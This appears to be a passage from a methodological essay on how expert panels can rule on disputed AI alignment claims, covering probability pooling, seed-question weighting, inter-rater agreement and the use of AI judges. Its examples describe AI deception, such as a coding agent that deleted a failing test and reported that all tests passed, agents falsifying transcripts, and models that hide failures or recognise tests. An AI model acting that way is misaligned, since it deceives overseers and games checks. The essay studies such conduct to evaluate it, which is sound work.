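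For one feature, the consensus description was "missing". The third researcher looked for that idea in the texts, found few matches and marked the description as needing revision. On a closer look, the researcher noticed that the texts expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and changed the label to "well explained". This happened with two more features. Kim and colleagues saw no such anchoring in the researchers who began with the texts, and recommend that software make users look at the evidence first.

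The evidence is thin, because it comes from one person, nobody assigned the reading order at random, and a reversed label reveals only the mistakes that a researcher later notices. But writing down a first judgment takes a few minutes, so a panel doesn't need strong evidence to require it. The panel should also withhold other people's conclusions until each judge has done this. A judge who first read Anthropic's July explanation of its cybersecurity incidents, that the models believed they were in a simulation, might have searched the record for signs of that belief and found plenty. The written judgments also let the panel check later how far the discussion moved people and whether they all moved towards the most senior member.

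Private estimates matter for a statistical reason too. If nine independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time, because the judges who are right usually outvote those who are wrong. Suppose instead that one case file in five is misleading, perhaps because it includes a chain of thought that hides the real cause of a model's behaviour. If each judge is right 30% of the time on those files and 80% of the time on the others, each is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is right only about 80% of the time. Adding more judges would not help, because a larger panel's majority would be wrong about the misleading files even more often.

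Correlated errors also weaken averaged estimates. Even at a correlation of 0.3, nine judges are equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones by the formula for panel size. Sealing the first estimates stops judges from adding to the correlation by copying one another, but it doesn't reduce errors that come from shared training or a misleading file. The panel needs evidence from more than one source to guard against a misleading file.

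Several judges can also be useful because together they read more. In the DECODE study, the three researchers each labelled only part of the reference set by hand, and software extended their labels to the rest. They scored 0.37 to 0.41 separately and 0.62 together, on a scale where 1 means full agreement with the reference labels. On their hand labels alone, the individuals scored 0.60 to 0.65, about as well as the group. Most of the gain came from replacing the software's guesses with a person's judgment, and majority voting added little. The reference labels were themselves one author's opinion, formed with help from a language model. A panel with a thousand transcripts could similarly have every judge read a shared subset and divide the rest among them.

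### Four experts, four answers

Suppose a panel asks whether a large, well-run trial would show that an interpretability method helps auditors find hidden objectives. After the discussion, four experts put the probability at 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The panel's answer depends on how the organisers combine these numbers. The last column gives the result if the most sceptical expert says 0.001 instead of 0.2.

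| Rule | Combined probability | With 0.001 in place of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Median | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The mean uses every expert's number, and anyone can check it. No expert can move it very far alone, since each of the four has only a quarter of the weight. However, it tends to be too close to 0.5 when the experts have different evidence. If all four reach 0.8 for independent reasons, their combined evidence justifies more than 0.8, but the mean is still 0.8.

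The median protects best against an extreme or captured panel member. A sceptic at the low end of the panel can answer 0.001 without changing it, and an enthusiast at the high end can answer 0.999. It also loses information, because it ignores how sure the outer experts are. With an even number of experts, the median is the mean of the middle two estimates.

To take the geometric mean of odds, one converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), which here gives 9, 1.5, 0.43 and 0.25. The fourth root of their product is 1.10, which corresponds to a probability of 0.52. An advantage of this rule is that the experts can update before or after pooling with the same result, because an experiment that doubles every expert's odds also doubles the combined odds. The arithmetic mean lacks this property. The same experiment would raise it from 0.50 to 0.62, whereas doubling the odds of 0.50 gives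 0.67. But extreme probabilities strongly affect the geometric mean, as the table shows. It suits experts who have good reasons for saying 0.001 rather than 0.01, and few people can distinguish those two probabilities on a question about interpretability.

Performance weights use evidence about who judges well. If the expert who said 0.9 earned a weight of 0.5 on good seed questions, ignoring that would waste information. But that expert then has half the total weight, and the four experts are equivalent to only about 2.8 equally weighted ones. If the seed questions were poor, the organisers have unbalanced the panel with arbitrary weights.

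If the ruling is "yes" whenever the probability exceeds one half, the geometric mean and the performance weights give a "yes", the median gives a "no", and the mean is exactly one half. The organisers therefore have to choose how to combine the estimates before they see any, or they could pick the method that gives the verdict they want. For an unweighted panel of five to nine members, the median is probably the safest choice when members may have an interest in the result, and the mean when they don't.

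When judges estimate a quantity, the analyst should average the probabilities they give to each possible value, not the ends of their ranges. Suppose one judge is 90% sure that an agent misleads its users in 0 to 1% of runs, and another is 90% sure that the figure is 10 to 11%. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6%, which both consider very unlikely. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) uses the same arithmetic to warn against this common mistake. Averaging the probabilities produces a wide distribution with two peaks, which preserves the disagreement.

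### Turning seed questions into weights

The obvious signs of skill are poor guides to how much weight each expert's judgment should get. In the study that Hemming and colleagues reanalysed, 58 experts predicted conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. Some individuals beat their group's average, but nobody could have identified them from their credentials. Jiang and colleagues cite similar findings for publication records and years of experience. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* reviews evidence that more confident people are no more accurate on average. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, therefore proposed measuring skill directly.

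Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. For every seed question, an expert gives three values. The truth should have a 5% chance of lying below the lowest, a 50% chance of lying below the middle one and a 95% chance of lying below the highest. The three values mark off four bins, which should catch the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Let p_k be the expected share for bin k, and s_k the share of the N seed questions on which the truth fell there. The mismatch between them is

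T = 2N Σ s_k ln(s_k / p_k)

where empty bins add nothing. The calibration score C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a T at least this large by bad luck. For four bins, one reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions and the truth falls in her four bins 0, 5, 4 and 1 times. Her T is about 1.5 and her calibration score is 0.68. A colleague gives much narrower ranges, and the truth falls in his bins 3, 2, 2 and 3 times, so it lies outside his 90% range on six of the ten questions. His T is about 15 and his calibration score is 0.002.

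Calibration alone would reward people for giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score:

I = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_k p_k ln(p_k / r_ik)

Here r_ik is the share of the plausible range for question i covered by bin k. The analyst takes that range from the lowest to the highest of the experts' values and the true value, then adds 10% at each end. An expert whose bins cover 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the range scores zero, and the score rises as her ranges narrow.

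An expert's weight is proportional to C × I if C is at least a cut-off α, and zero otherwise. To set α, the analyst tries different values, scores each resulting combination on the seed questions as if it were one more expert, and keeps the value whose combination has the highest C × I.

Calibration affects the product much more than informativeness does. The first expert would still have more than 100 times the weight of her overconfident colleague if he were three times as informative as she is. The weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 in the interpretability example are therefore much more even than those the full model usually produces. Calleo reanalysed a study of political violence in which all 15 experts had calibration scores below 0.001, yet the best of them received 98% of the weight. Across 45 published studies, three quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05.

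### Does weighting beat a plain average?

Early comparisons favoured Cooke's model, but they were too easy. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that they measured success by C × I, the same quantity that sets the weights, and used the same seed questions. In one such test, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies.

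For a harder test, they calculated the weights from 80% of the seed questions, scored the combined answers on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42. On the held-back questions, performance weights had a somewhat lower average calibration score than equal weights (0.43 against 0.54) but much narrower ranges. Narrower ranges are more useful to an engineer deciding how high to build a dyke than to a panel that mainly wants to know on which side of a threshold the truth lies.

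Success on C × I may also not carry over to other measures. Colson and Cooke report that Eggstaff and colleagues tested this on 62 studies by comparing only how close the central estimates were to the truth. Performance weights gave the closer estimate in 74% of 75 million comparisons on held-back questions. These comparisons come from splitting the same studies in every possible way, so they are far weaker evidence than 75 million independent comparisons would be, but the result does answer part of the objection.

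Performance weighting improves accuracy only modestly over equal weighting. Cooke and colleagues found that a simple average of the experts' central estimates had a typical error 1.65 times that of performance weighting and 1.46 times that of an equally weighted combination of the experts' full distributions. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking experts for their uncertainty and combining the full distributions. Performance weights reduced the remaining error by roughly a tenth, apparently on the same questions used to set the weights.

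Earlier researchers who left out one seed question at a time had mixed results. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which is not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they extended the sample to 40. Cooke argues that leaving out one question is unfair to his method. If one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often, both deserve equal weight. But if the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert, who then gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast gives the missing toss only a 32% chance of tails, although it landed tails. This bias is real, but it shrinks when the experts differ less.

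Some experts are better than others at this kind of question, though critics also suspect that the differences are mostly luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel. If nobody has lasting skill, shuffled panels should have about the same mixture of good and bad scores as real ones. The real panels differed from the shuffled ones far more than chance would explain.

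Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, still doubt that unequal weights bring significant benefits, because it is hard to construct a valid measure of expertise. Hemming and colleagues found that weights could improve judgments in their ecological case, but with "no a-priori guarantee of improvement". Calleo's simulations suggest a reason for these mixed results. With eight simulated experts and 20 seed questions, weights proportional to C × I without a cut-off reduced the error on new questions by 13–19% compared with equal weights. Optimising the cut-off removed most or all of this gain, because it left nearly all the weight with one or two experts.

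Much of the favourable evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators, but their data are public and Calleo's results broadly support mild weighting. A panel with good seed questions can expect a modest gain from weights without a cut-off. It should probably also cap each member's weight, since people are unlikely to accept a nine-member panel whose verdict is one member's opinion.

### Seed questions for alignment

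Hemming and colleagues say that good seed questions draw on the same knowledge as the real question and have a similar format. An expert shouldn't be able to guess the answer easily, but should have some basis for a judgment. Studies usually include 10 to 15 seed questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) adds that more questions give better estimates of each expert's skill, and that this matters most if the questions have yes-or-no answers. On ten such questions, an expert who is right 60% of the time has a more than one-in-five chance of matching or beating one who is right 80% of the time.

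Planted-truth cases are the most obvious source of questions with known answers. Organisers could train a model to hide failed tests only from users who seem inexperienced, measure how often it does so in new runs, then give the judges a short case file and ask them to estimate that percentage, with a range. Some of the models should have nothing planted in them. The 2025 auditing exercise, in which teams looked for a hidden objective, could supply similar questions, such as how many teams with a given tool found it. But skill at judging planted traits may not extend to natural ones, which can be harder to find.

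Old disputes that have since been settled take less work to prepare. "Will sparse autoencoder classifiers improve the average score on 113 classification tasks?" would have been an excellent question in 2024, but anyone qualified to sit on an interpretability panel now knows the answer, so it would test memory. Organisers would have to use obscure results or disguise the models and methods. Settled disputes are also a biased sample, because they were usually settled by finding a good measurement, and panels exist for disputes where nobody has found one.

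Experts can't answer a seed question from memory if nobody has published the result yet. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, which used Cooke's model for food-borne disease, describes the ideal seed question as one whose answer is unknown when the experts respond but becomes known later. Evaluators and developers produce such answers every week. For example, the UK AI Security Institute could have asked judges to predict how often Mythos 5 would continue its attack when the institute replayed it with all the signs it had added that the maintainer was real. The model continued every time, so a judge whose upper limit was 60% would have learned that her limit was too low. Organisers would have to collect the predictions before the experiment ran and keep the results from the judges' friends in the laboratory.

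Ten questions about replays of one model would be a poor set of seed questions, however. If that model is unusually persistent, every judge will err in the same direction on all ten, and even a well-calibrated judge will look incompetent. Calleo found this problem in three social science studies whose seed questions asked for the same kinds of quantity in different regions and periods. Their 18 to 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, adding more questions can never provide more information than about 15 independent ones would. An alignment panel should therefore draw its seed questions from different developers, models and kinds of experiment.

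### Why skill on the seeds may not carry over

All the cross-validation studies test whether people who do well on some seed questions also do well on others. They rarely test the question the experts were hired to answer, because its answer seldom becomes known, as Colson and Cooke acknowledge. In engineering, the seed questions are often similar to the target question, for example about the spread of a different gas. There is also some evidence that seed questions can detect expertise within a field. In an early experiment by Cooke and Goossens, teachers at a technical institute scored better than their students on technical questions.

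Accuracy on seed questions is weaker evidence of good judgment about alignment claims, because seed questions must have answers and vague claims don't. A judge might predict every replay percentage correctly and still have an eccentric view of what "deceptive" means. Giving her half the weight in a ruling about deception would also give her half the say over the definition, though her forecasts don't show that she is good at defining the term. Similarly, SCORE found that whether a scientific result survives a new analysis of the same data is only weakly related to whether it survives a new study. A judge who is good at predicting one may therefore have no special insight into the other.

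Seeds can also bring back the conflicts of interest that the panel's organisers tried to remove. People who have worked with a developer's models will probably predict those models' behaviour best, so if most of the seeds come from that developer, the formula will give more weight to its former employees and regular contractors. Models also change quickly, so a judge who learned from last year's models which warning signs to trust may be badly wrong about a new model that recognises tests more often.

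The panel can avoid much of this damage by applying performance weights only to predictions of measurable results. For Mythos 5, such weights could help estimate how often it would repeat its conduct in other cybersecurity exercises, which is one part of the proposed verdict. The judges would have equal votes on whether the conduct should be called "deceptive". The panel should also publish the equally weighted estimate beside the performance-weighted one. If the two fall on opposite sides of the threshold, as 0.45 and 0.68 would, the ruling depends on how well the seed questions represent the real one, so readers should be able to see those questions.

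## Measuring whether the judges agree

The judges' combined answer doesn't show how much they differed, whichever formula is used. A combined probability of 0.5 could come from a panel whose judges all consider the question a toss-up, or from one split evenly between judges certain that the claim is true and judges certain that it is false. In the second case, a slightly different set of judges could have produced the opposite ruling. Readers need a measure of inter-rater reliability, the agreement between different judges on the same cases, to tell how far a verdict depends on who sat on the panel.

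Measuring agreement among the judges takes many cases. When a panel rules on a single incident, readers can only count the votes. The panel members should therefore label a few dozen similar transcripts separately, before any discussion, and calculate their agreement on those.

### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of cases on which two judges give the same answer. It misleads when one answer is much more common than the other. Two judges who each call a random 95% of transcripts honest, without reading any, will agree on about 90% of them.

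Cohen's kappa, for two judges who sort cases into categories, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two judges read 100 transcripts and agree on 90. If each calls 15 transcripts deceptive, they would agree by chance on 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 74.5% of the 100, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61. The same 90% agreement gives a quite different kappa when deceptive verdicts are more or less common.

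| Transcripts each judge calls deceptive | Both call deceptive | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 15 | 10 | 74.5% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0 | 90.5% | −0.05 |

In the last row, the judges never agreed that any transcript was deceptive. The kappa of 0.61 is still very uncertain even with 100 transcripts, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.84.

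Kappa also falls when deception is rare, even if the judges are just as skilled. Suppose two judges each label 95% of transcripts correctly and make their mistakes independently. Their kappa is 0.81 if half the transcripts are deceptive, but 0.14 if one in a hundred is. A panel that measures kappa on a balanced set of planted-truth cases will therefore probably get a higher value than it would on a month of ordinary records.

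Statisticians call the extreme version of this the kappa paradox. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), three annotators judged whether a model's interpretation of an ambiguous question fitted the answer it gave. All three agreed on more than 80% of the pairs, but kappa was low because over 90% of the judgments were positive. The researchers also reported Gwet's AC1, an alternative that assumes less chance agreement when one answer dominates. But AC1 can be high even when judges never agree on the rarer answer. It would be 0.89 for the two judges who never agreed on a deceptive transcript, higher than the 0.80 for the pair who agreed on 45. A panel should publish the counts along with any coefficient, so readers can see how often the judges agreed on the rarer answer.

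Krippendorff's alpha suits panels with more than two judges, or with judges who each read only some of the transcripts. It is

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the average disagreement between judges on the same case and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set. It can also count a gap between 1 and 5 as worse than a gap between 4 and 5.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, estimates how much of the variation in numerical scores comes from differences between the cases, rather than from differences between the judges and random error. ICC(2,1), the version that describes a single judge, counts it as disagreement if one judge is always a point stricter than another. This is the right version for a panel that compares scores with a fixed threshold. If the panel only wants to rank methods from best to worst, a constant difference in strictness is harmless,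 and a version that ignores it would be fairer.

### How many judges would be enough

Averaging several unreliable judges gives a more reliable score. If r is the reliability of one judge, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of k judges:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If a single judge's reliability is 0.2, the average of nine judges has a reliability (R) of 0.69. Reaching 0.8 takes 16 judges, because 16 × 0.2 / (1 + 15 × 0.2) = 3.2 / 4 = 0.8. R measures how closely the average of these 16 judges would track the average of another 16 judges of the same kind, not how close either average is to the truth.

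There is no single threshold for acceptable agreement. A kappa of 0.65 is "substantial" on one common scale, and an ICC of 0.65 is "good" on another, but Krippendorff advised against drawing conclusions from data with an alpha below about 0.67. A panel should choose its threshold before it sees the results. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) did this for seven AI models that classified 186 claims about interpretability, requiring an alpha above 0.6. A ruling that could stop a release probably needs a higher threshold.

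### Agreement on deception labels in 2026

Several research groups have measured agreement on labels like those a panel would use. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) had two deception researchers label 600 responses from scenarios that gave a model a reason to mislead, such as one with a financial adviser under pressure to misstate a risk. They labelled both the model's answers and the reasoning it wrote beforehand. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had two researchers label 100 responses to software engineering requests. Half of the requests contained impossible demands, and the other half openly asked for help misleading someone.

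Two other groups studied games. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) placed four AI players among four rooms and told only one player which room was deadly. Three annotators then classified what that player did with the information. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), annotators searched game logs for deceptive acts by impostors.

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) paid online annotators without specialist knowledge to read conversations in which one AI agent usually tried to influence another. They had two people read 53 of the conversations. The remaining two studies measured agreement between AI judges. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same rubric and the same 600 responses. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) had three models score how susceptible agents in a simulated New York were to manipulation.

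| Study | What the judges decided | Did they have to infer intent? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Whether a response distorted or hid facts | No | κ = 0.87 for thoughts, 0.84 for answers |
| *Lies We Can See* | Which of 23 kinds of deceptive act occurred | Yes | κ = 0.79 |
| Casey and colleagues | Which of eight kinds of behaviour the informed player showed | No | α = 0.71 |
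| Liu and colleagues, impossible demands | Whether the model saw the problem and gave a misleading answer anyway | Partly | 92% |
| Liu and colleagues, requests to mislead | Whether the answer helped the user mislead someone | No | 90% |
| Asad and colleagues | Whether a response deliberately misled someone | Yes | κ = 0.39 to 0.80, depending on the pair of AI judges |
| Smith, Guo and colleagues, conduct | Whether an agent persuaded, threatened, refused or changed its proposal | No | κ = 0.27 |
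| *CONSCIENTIA* | How susceptible an agent was to manipulation | Partly | α = 0.20 |
| Smith, Guo and colleagues, false claims | Whether an AI scorer was right to flag a statement as false | No | κ = 0.01, with 77% agreement |

Narrower definitions, especially those that leave out intent, may produce more agreement. The first row fits this, and so does *CONSCIENTIA*, where the judges had to tell a harmless detour from a subtle manipulation. The paper avoids basing strong claims on those scores.

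Other rows don't fit the pattern. Casey and colleagues used a broad definition, which counts a player as deceptive even if it only stays silent about the deadly room. Their annotators still agreed fairly well, probably because the rubric broke the decision into checks. The annotators judged how clearly the player had warned the others and whether it had committed any of four listed acts, such as proposing the deadly room to someone. A rule then assigned the category based on those checks.

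By contrast, Smith, Guo and colleagues defined a false claim narrowly, as a statement that the documents in the scenario contradict, yet their annotators agreed no more often than expected by chance. This result is weak evidence about the definition, because the annotators saw only statements that an AI scorer had already flagged, and they accepted about 85% of the flags. Two people accepting flags at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time, and there were too few wrong flags to show whether the annotators could recognise them.

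Having to infer intent didn't prevent agreement in *Lies We Can See*. But an impostor's role supplies a motive, so its intent is easier to judge than that of an agent that was only supposed to complete a task. Liu and colleagues found almost the same agreement whether or not their researchers had to decide if the model had recognised a problem (46 of 50 responses against 45). The researchers could often find the answer in the thoughts the model had written down.

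Agreement also varied when the definition stayed the same. Asad and colleagues had four AI judges apply one rubric to the same set of responses, and the kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.39 to 0.80. In the study by Cai and colleagues, agreement between the two researchers was only 0.55 on answers about education, well below their overall figure. The judges, the material and the use of step-by-step checks therefore seem to matter at least as much as the breadth of the definition. Comparing different studies can't separate these causes, but a panel could separate them on its practice transcripts by asking a random half of the judges whether the model misled someone and the other half whether it meant to.

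### Rating explanations of models

People seem to agree less about whether an explanation of a model is good. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that answers questions about the parts of small neural networks, such as which parts of an image classifier respond to dogs. Nine evaluators rated the answers for each system. For the first system, the single-rater ICC was between 0.04 and 0.11, and alpha was close to zero. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of all nine ratings a reliability of only about 0.27 to 0.53.

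Chouman and colleagues attribute this to calibration that varies with expertise, so that a novice and a specialist might give different scores to an answer they found equally good. This may be right, but the scores were also high, at over 4 out of 5. If nearly all the answers are good, they differ too little for judges to agree on which are better, and the ICC will be near zero however careful the judges are. Including some deliberately wrong answers would show whether the judges could tell good answers from bad ones.

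Participants in a second study, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), also agreed little when they ranked several versions of an explanation by how helpful they were. Kendall's W, which measures agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.003 and 0.079. The study attributes this to the complexity of the task and to individual differences in how people took in the information.

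Agreement was much higher on a task with right answers. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) asked people to find the one text in a group that did not activate a given sparse autoencoder feature. This should be easy if the feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. Two people's success rates across 40 features correlated at 0.87, so they mostly found the same features easy. The sample was small, with three to five attempts per feature, and the task measures only whether people can recognise a pattern. But the result is a reason to measure how much an explanation improves people's predictions, as Barez and colleagues proposed, rather than ask judges how good the explanation is.

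### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

The most thorough study of expert disagreement about AI safety comes from mental health. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 responses by four language models to invented messages from people with psychiatric symptoms. The psychiatrists did not know which model had written each response. They rated each one from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity of potential harm, empathy, and clarity about the limits of an AI. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales and discussing practice ratings.

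The single-rater ICC ranged from 0.087 for clarity about limits to 0.295 for active listening. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised these figures to 0.22 and 0.56, respectively. If the assumptions of the Spearman–Brown formula hold, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about ten psychiatrists for active listening and 42 for clarity about limits.

The psychiatrists disagreed considerably about every category of response. Disagreement was among the highest for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or self-harm, with average deviations of 0.60 and 0.57 of a scale point, and lowest for responses about attention-deficit disorder, at 0.46. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the worst categories, but by their own figures disagreement was slightly higher for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The gap between suicide and attention-deficit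 disorder is statistically significant but is about a seventh of a point.

Much of the disagreement was consistent. On clarity about limits, one psychiatrist, Expert C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4. In interviews, C explained that a high score required the model to remind the user explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. A required only that the response not claim to be therapy and that it suggest professional help. More generally, A looked first for anything that could hurt the user, the third psychiatrist cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and C stressed the user's culture and circumstances.

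Alpha for clarity about limits was −0.20, which the study describes as structured disagreement worse than chance. This could happen because the psychiatrists used different parts of the scale, even if they didn't rank the responses in opposite orders. For example, if one rater gave every response a 4, another a 3 and a third a 2, alpha would be about −0.5.

One part of the evidence for coherent outlooks is also weaker than it looks. Jafari and colleagues argue that C saw the responses as both the least adequate and the most harmful, because C gave the highest harm scores, above 4.7 on average. But they say in one place that 5 is the best score on every factor, and in another that a higher score means more harm. If 5 was the best score, C considered the responses the least harmful.

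### Better rubrics or false consensus

Jafari and colleagues doubt that further training or adjudication would solve the problem. They think longer discussion might only teach the experts to conform, and the ratings would no longer be independent professional opinions. An adjudicator would also have to make one expert give up a defensible clinical philosophy. Adjudication assumes that discussion can reveal a correct answer, but one of the psychiatrists said, "There's no blood test for a good response." The result would be a false consensus that hides a real difference in values.

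Some common practices deserve this criticism. Cai and colleagues had their two researchers settle disagreements through discussion and treated the results as a gold standard. Their kappa was above 0.8, so few cases changed. At the psychiatrists' level of agreement, labels produced this way would mainly reflect which judge had prevailed in the discussion.

But the study leaves open whether better rubrics would work. Ninety minutes is not long for eight new scales, and Jafari and colleagues accept that more calibration might remove some differences. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so nobody knows how much of the variation came from psychiatrists who would have rated the same response differently a week later. Scores for severity and likelihood of harm also had a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that the psychiatrists were partly scoring a general impression of risk.

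The dispute over clarity about limits looks especially easy to reduce with a better rubric. The rubric could separate the factual question of whether the response states that it comes from an AI and not a professional from the value question of whether it has to. A and C would probably agree on the first almost every time, and they could disagree openly about the second without either giving up a clinical philosophy. Smith, Guo and colleagues found similar ambiguities when they read 48 cases in which annotators had rejected their AI scorer's labels. Twelve were errors by the scorer, and almost all the others came from an unclear rubric. It didn't specify, for instance, whether an agent that offered a concession after a rejection had "changed its proposal".

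Judges could reliably agree on a count of disclaimers, but the count wouldn't measure whether a suicidal user was safer, which is what matters here. The $100 billion profit test for AGI has the same flaw. A panel should use rubrics and training to remove disagreement about what a response contains. But these methods can't establish what makes a response good, and a panel that trains its members until they agree on that has chosen one set of values without saying so.

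### Two committees, one paper

Members of an alignment panel read, discuss and decide together, so the reliability of the whole procedure matters more than that of any one member. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice measured the reliability of its own review process by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees.

In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, found that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. In 2021 Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%. Since the conference accepts fewer than a quarter of submissions, committees deciding at random would have disagreed on about 35%, so the 2021 figure corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.34. In both years, each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.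 They agreed more often on rejections, and in 2021 each accepted only about 15% of the papers that the other rejected.

Cortes and Lawrence later compared the 2014 papers' review scores with their citations. The scores did not correlate with citations among accepted papers, but did among rejected ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but the result is consistent with rejections having been more stable than acceptances.

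Conference reviewers have less time than an alignment panel would, and they compare papers for a limited number of places, which forces close decisions. Beygelzimer and colleagues thought a more selective conference would be even more arbitrary. A panel that rules on whether an interpretability method works might therefore be fairly consistent in rejecting hopeless methods and much less consistent in choosing among respectable ones. Organisers can check this by giving a second panel the same file for a sample of cases. This doubles the work on those cases, but it is the only direct test of whether different judges would reach the same verdict.

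### What to do when agreement is low

A low coefficient doesn't show why the judges disagree, so they should look at where they disagree before choosing a remedy. It helps if each judge has labelled a few of the practice transcripts twice, some weeks apart and without warning. Judges who contradict their own earlier labels are having trouble with the task, while judges who are consistent but differ from one another probably hold different standards.

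If the disagreements cluster around one word or clause of the rubric, the panel should refine the question using the practice transcripts. It should then measure agreement again on new transcripts, because a revised rubric is likely to look good on the cases used to revise it. The panel must finalize the wording before the judges vote on the real case, so that a chair who dislikes the result can't keep rewording the question until the answer changes.

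If the disagreements are scattered and individual judges are inconsistent, more judges will help. Raising reliability from 0.4 to 0.8 takes six judges, which a panel can manage. Starting from 0.1, it would take 36, so the organisers would do better to look for an easier question or better evidence.

If the judges fall into stable camps, the panel should report the split. Suppose nine judges consider the coding agent that deleted a failing test and reported that all tests passed. Six call the report deceptive, and three don't, because they require evidence that the agent was keeping track of what the user believed. A reader who knows this can apply whichever standard suits their decision. Averaging the verdicts would give only a score of 67% deceptive, which none of the nine believes. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to declare their framework before rating. Here, the judges would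 state in advance what they require for deception, so that nobody could choose a standard to fit their verdict.

When the panel splits, the developer still has to decide whether to release the model, so the rules should also say what happens then. Jafari and colleagues recommend treating strong disagreement as a reason for the system to behave more cautiously or for human review. For an agent, that could mean further tests or tighter monitoring until the panel can rule again. But if any dissent triggers this, one eccentric or captured member can delay every release. A panel of nine could require at least three dissenters, each giving written reasons that refer to the evidence.

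## Using AI models to read the evidence and judge it

Some incidents produce more evidence than a panel can read. Even if each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack were only a million words long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 67 hours to read one and more than 40 working years to read them all. A panel ruling on an incident of that size has to use AI models, as METR did, so it must decide what the models may do and how to check their work.

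### Searching, summarising and voting

An AI model can search the record for relevant passages, summarise them for the human judges, or vote on the verdict itself.

A search can raise false alarms or miss things. False alarms only take time to read. When METR searched for agents that had considered alerting a human, three to six of the ten hits were real, and a person can sort through ten passages quickly. Misses do more harm because nobody notices them. METR's first search for deception missed the falsified transcripts, and the investigators learned how common these were only after they had come across some examples and searched specifically for tampering.

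A panel should therefore run several differently worded searches with different models, and look at any passage that at least one search flags. If two models each miss 10% of the relevant passages, both miss the same passage 1% of the time if their misses are independent, and 5.5% of the time if their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

Summaries are riskier, because all the judges read the same one and a slanted summary pushes them all the same way. The organisers could ask one developer's model for the strongest case that the agent was deceptive, and a different developer's model for the strongest innocent explanation. Each claim should link to a passage in the log that the judges can open.

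Letting AI models vote needs the most justification. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three people labelled 200 runs by coding agents, and three AI judges then assessed the same runs. The AI judges agreed well with people on narrow checks, such as whether the agent had damaged its environment. They struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking everything it did through a long log. Ruling on intent is more like judging whether an agent followed its instructions than like making a narrow check.

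### Testing the experts, then the AI judge

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step validation. Experts first apply a written standard separately to the same cases, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, has to reach 0.67. If it doesn't, senior experts look for ambiguities and revise the standard. The team then freezes the standard, tunes an AI judge to reproduce the experts' labels, and tests it on cases not used in the tuning. Freezing the standard stops the team from redefining the labels to suit the AI.

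The AI judge passes if its F1 score is above 0.70:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

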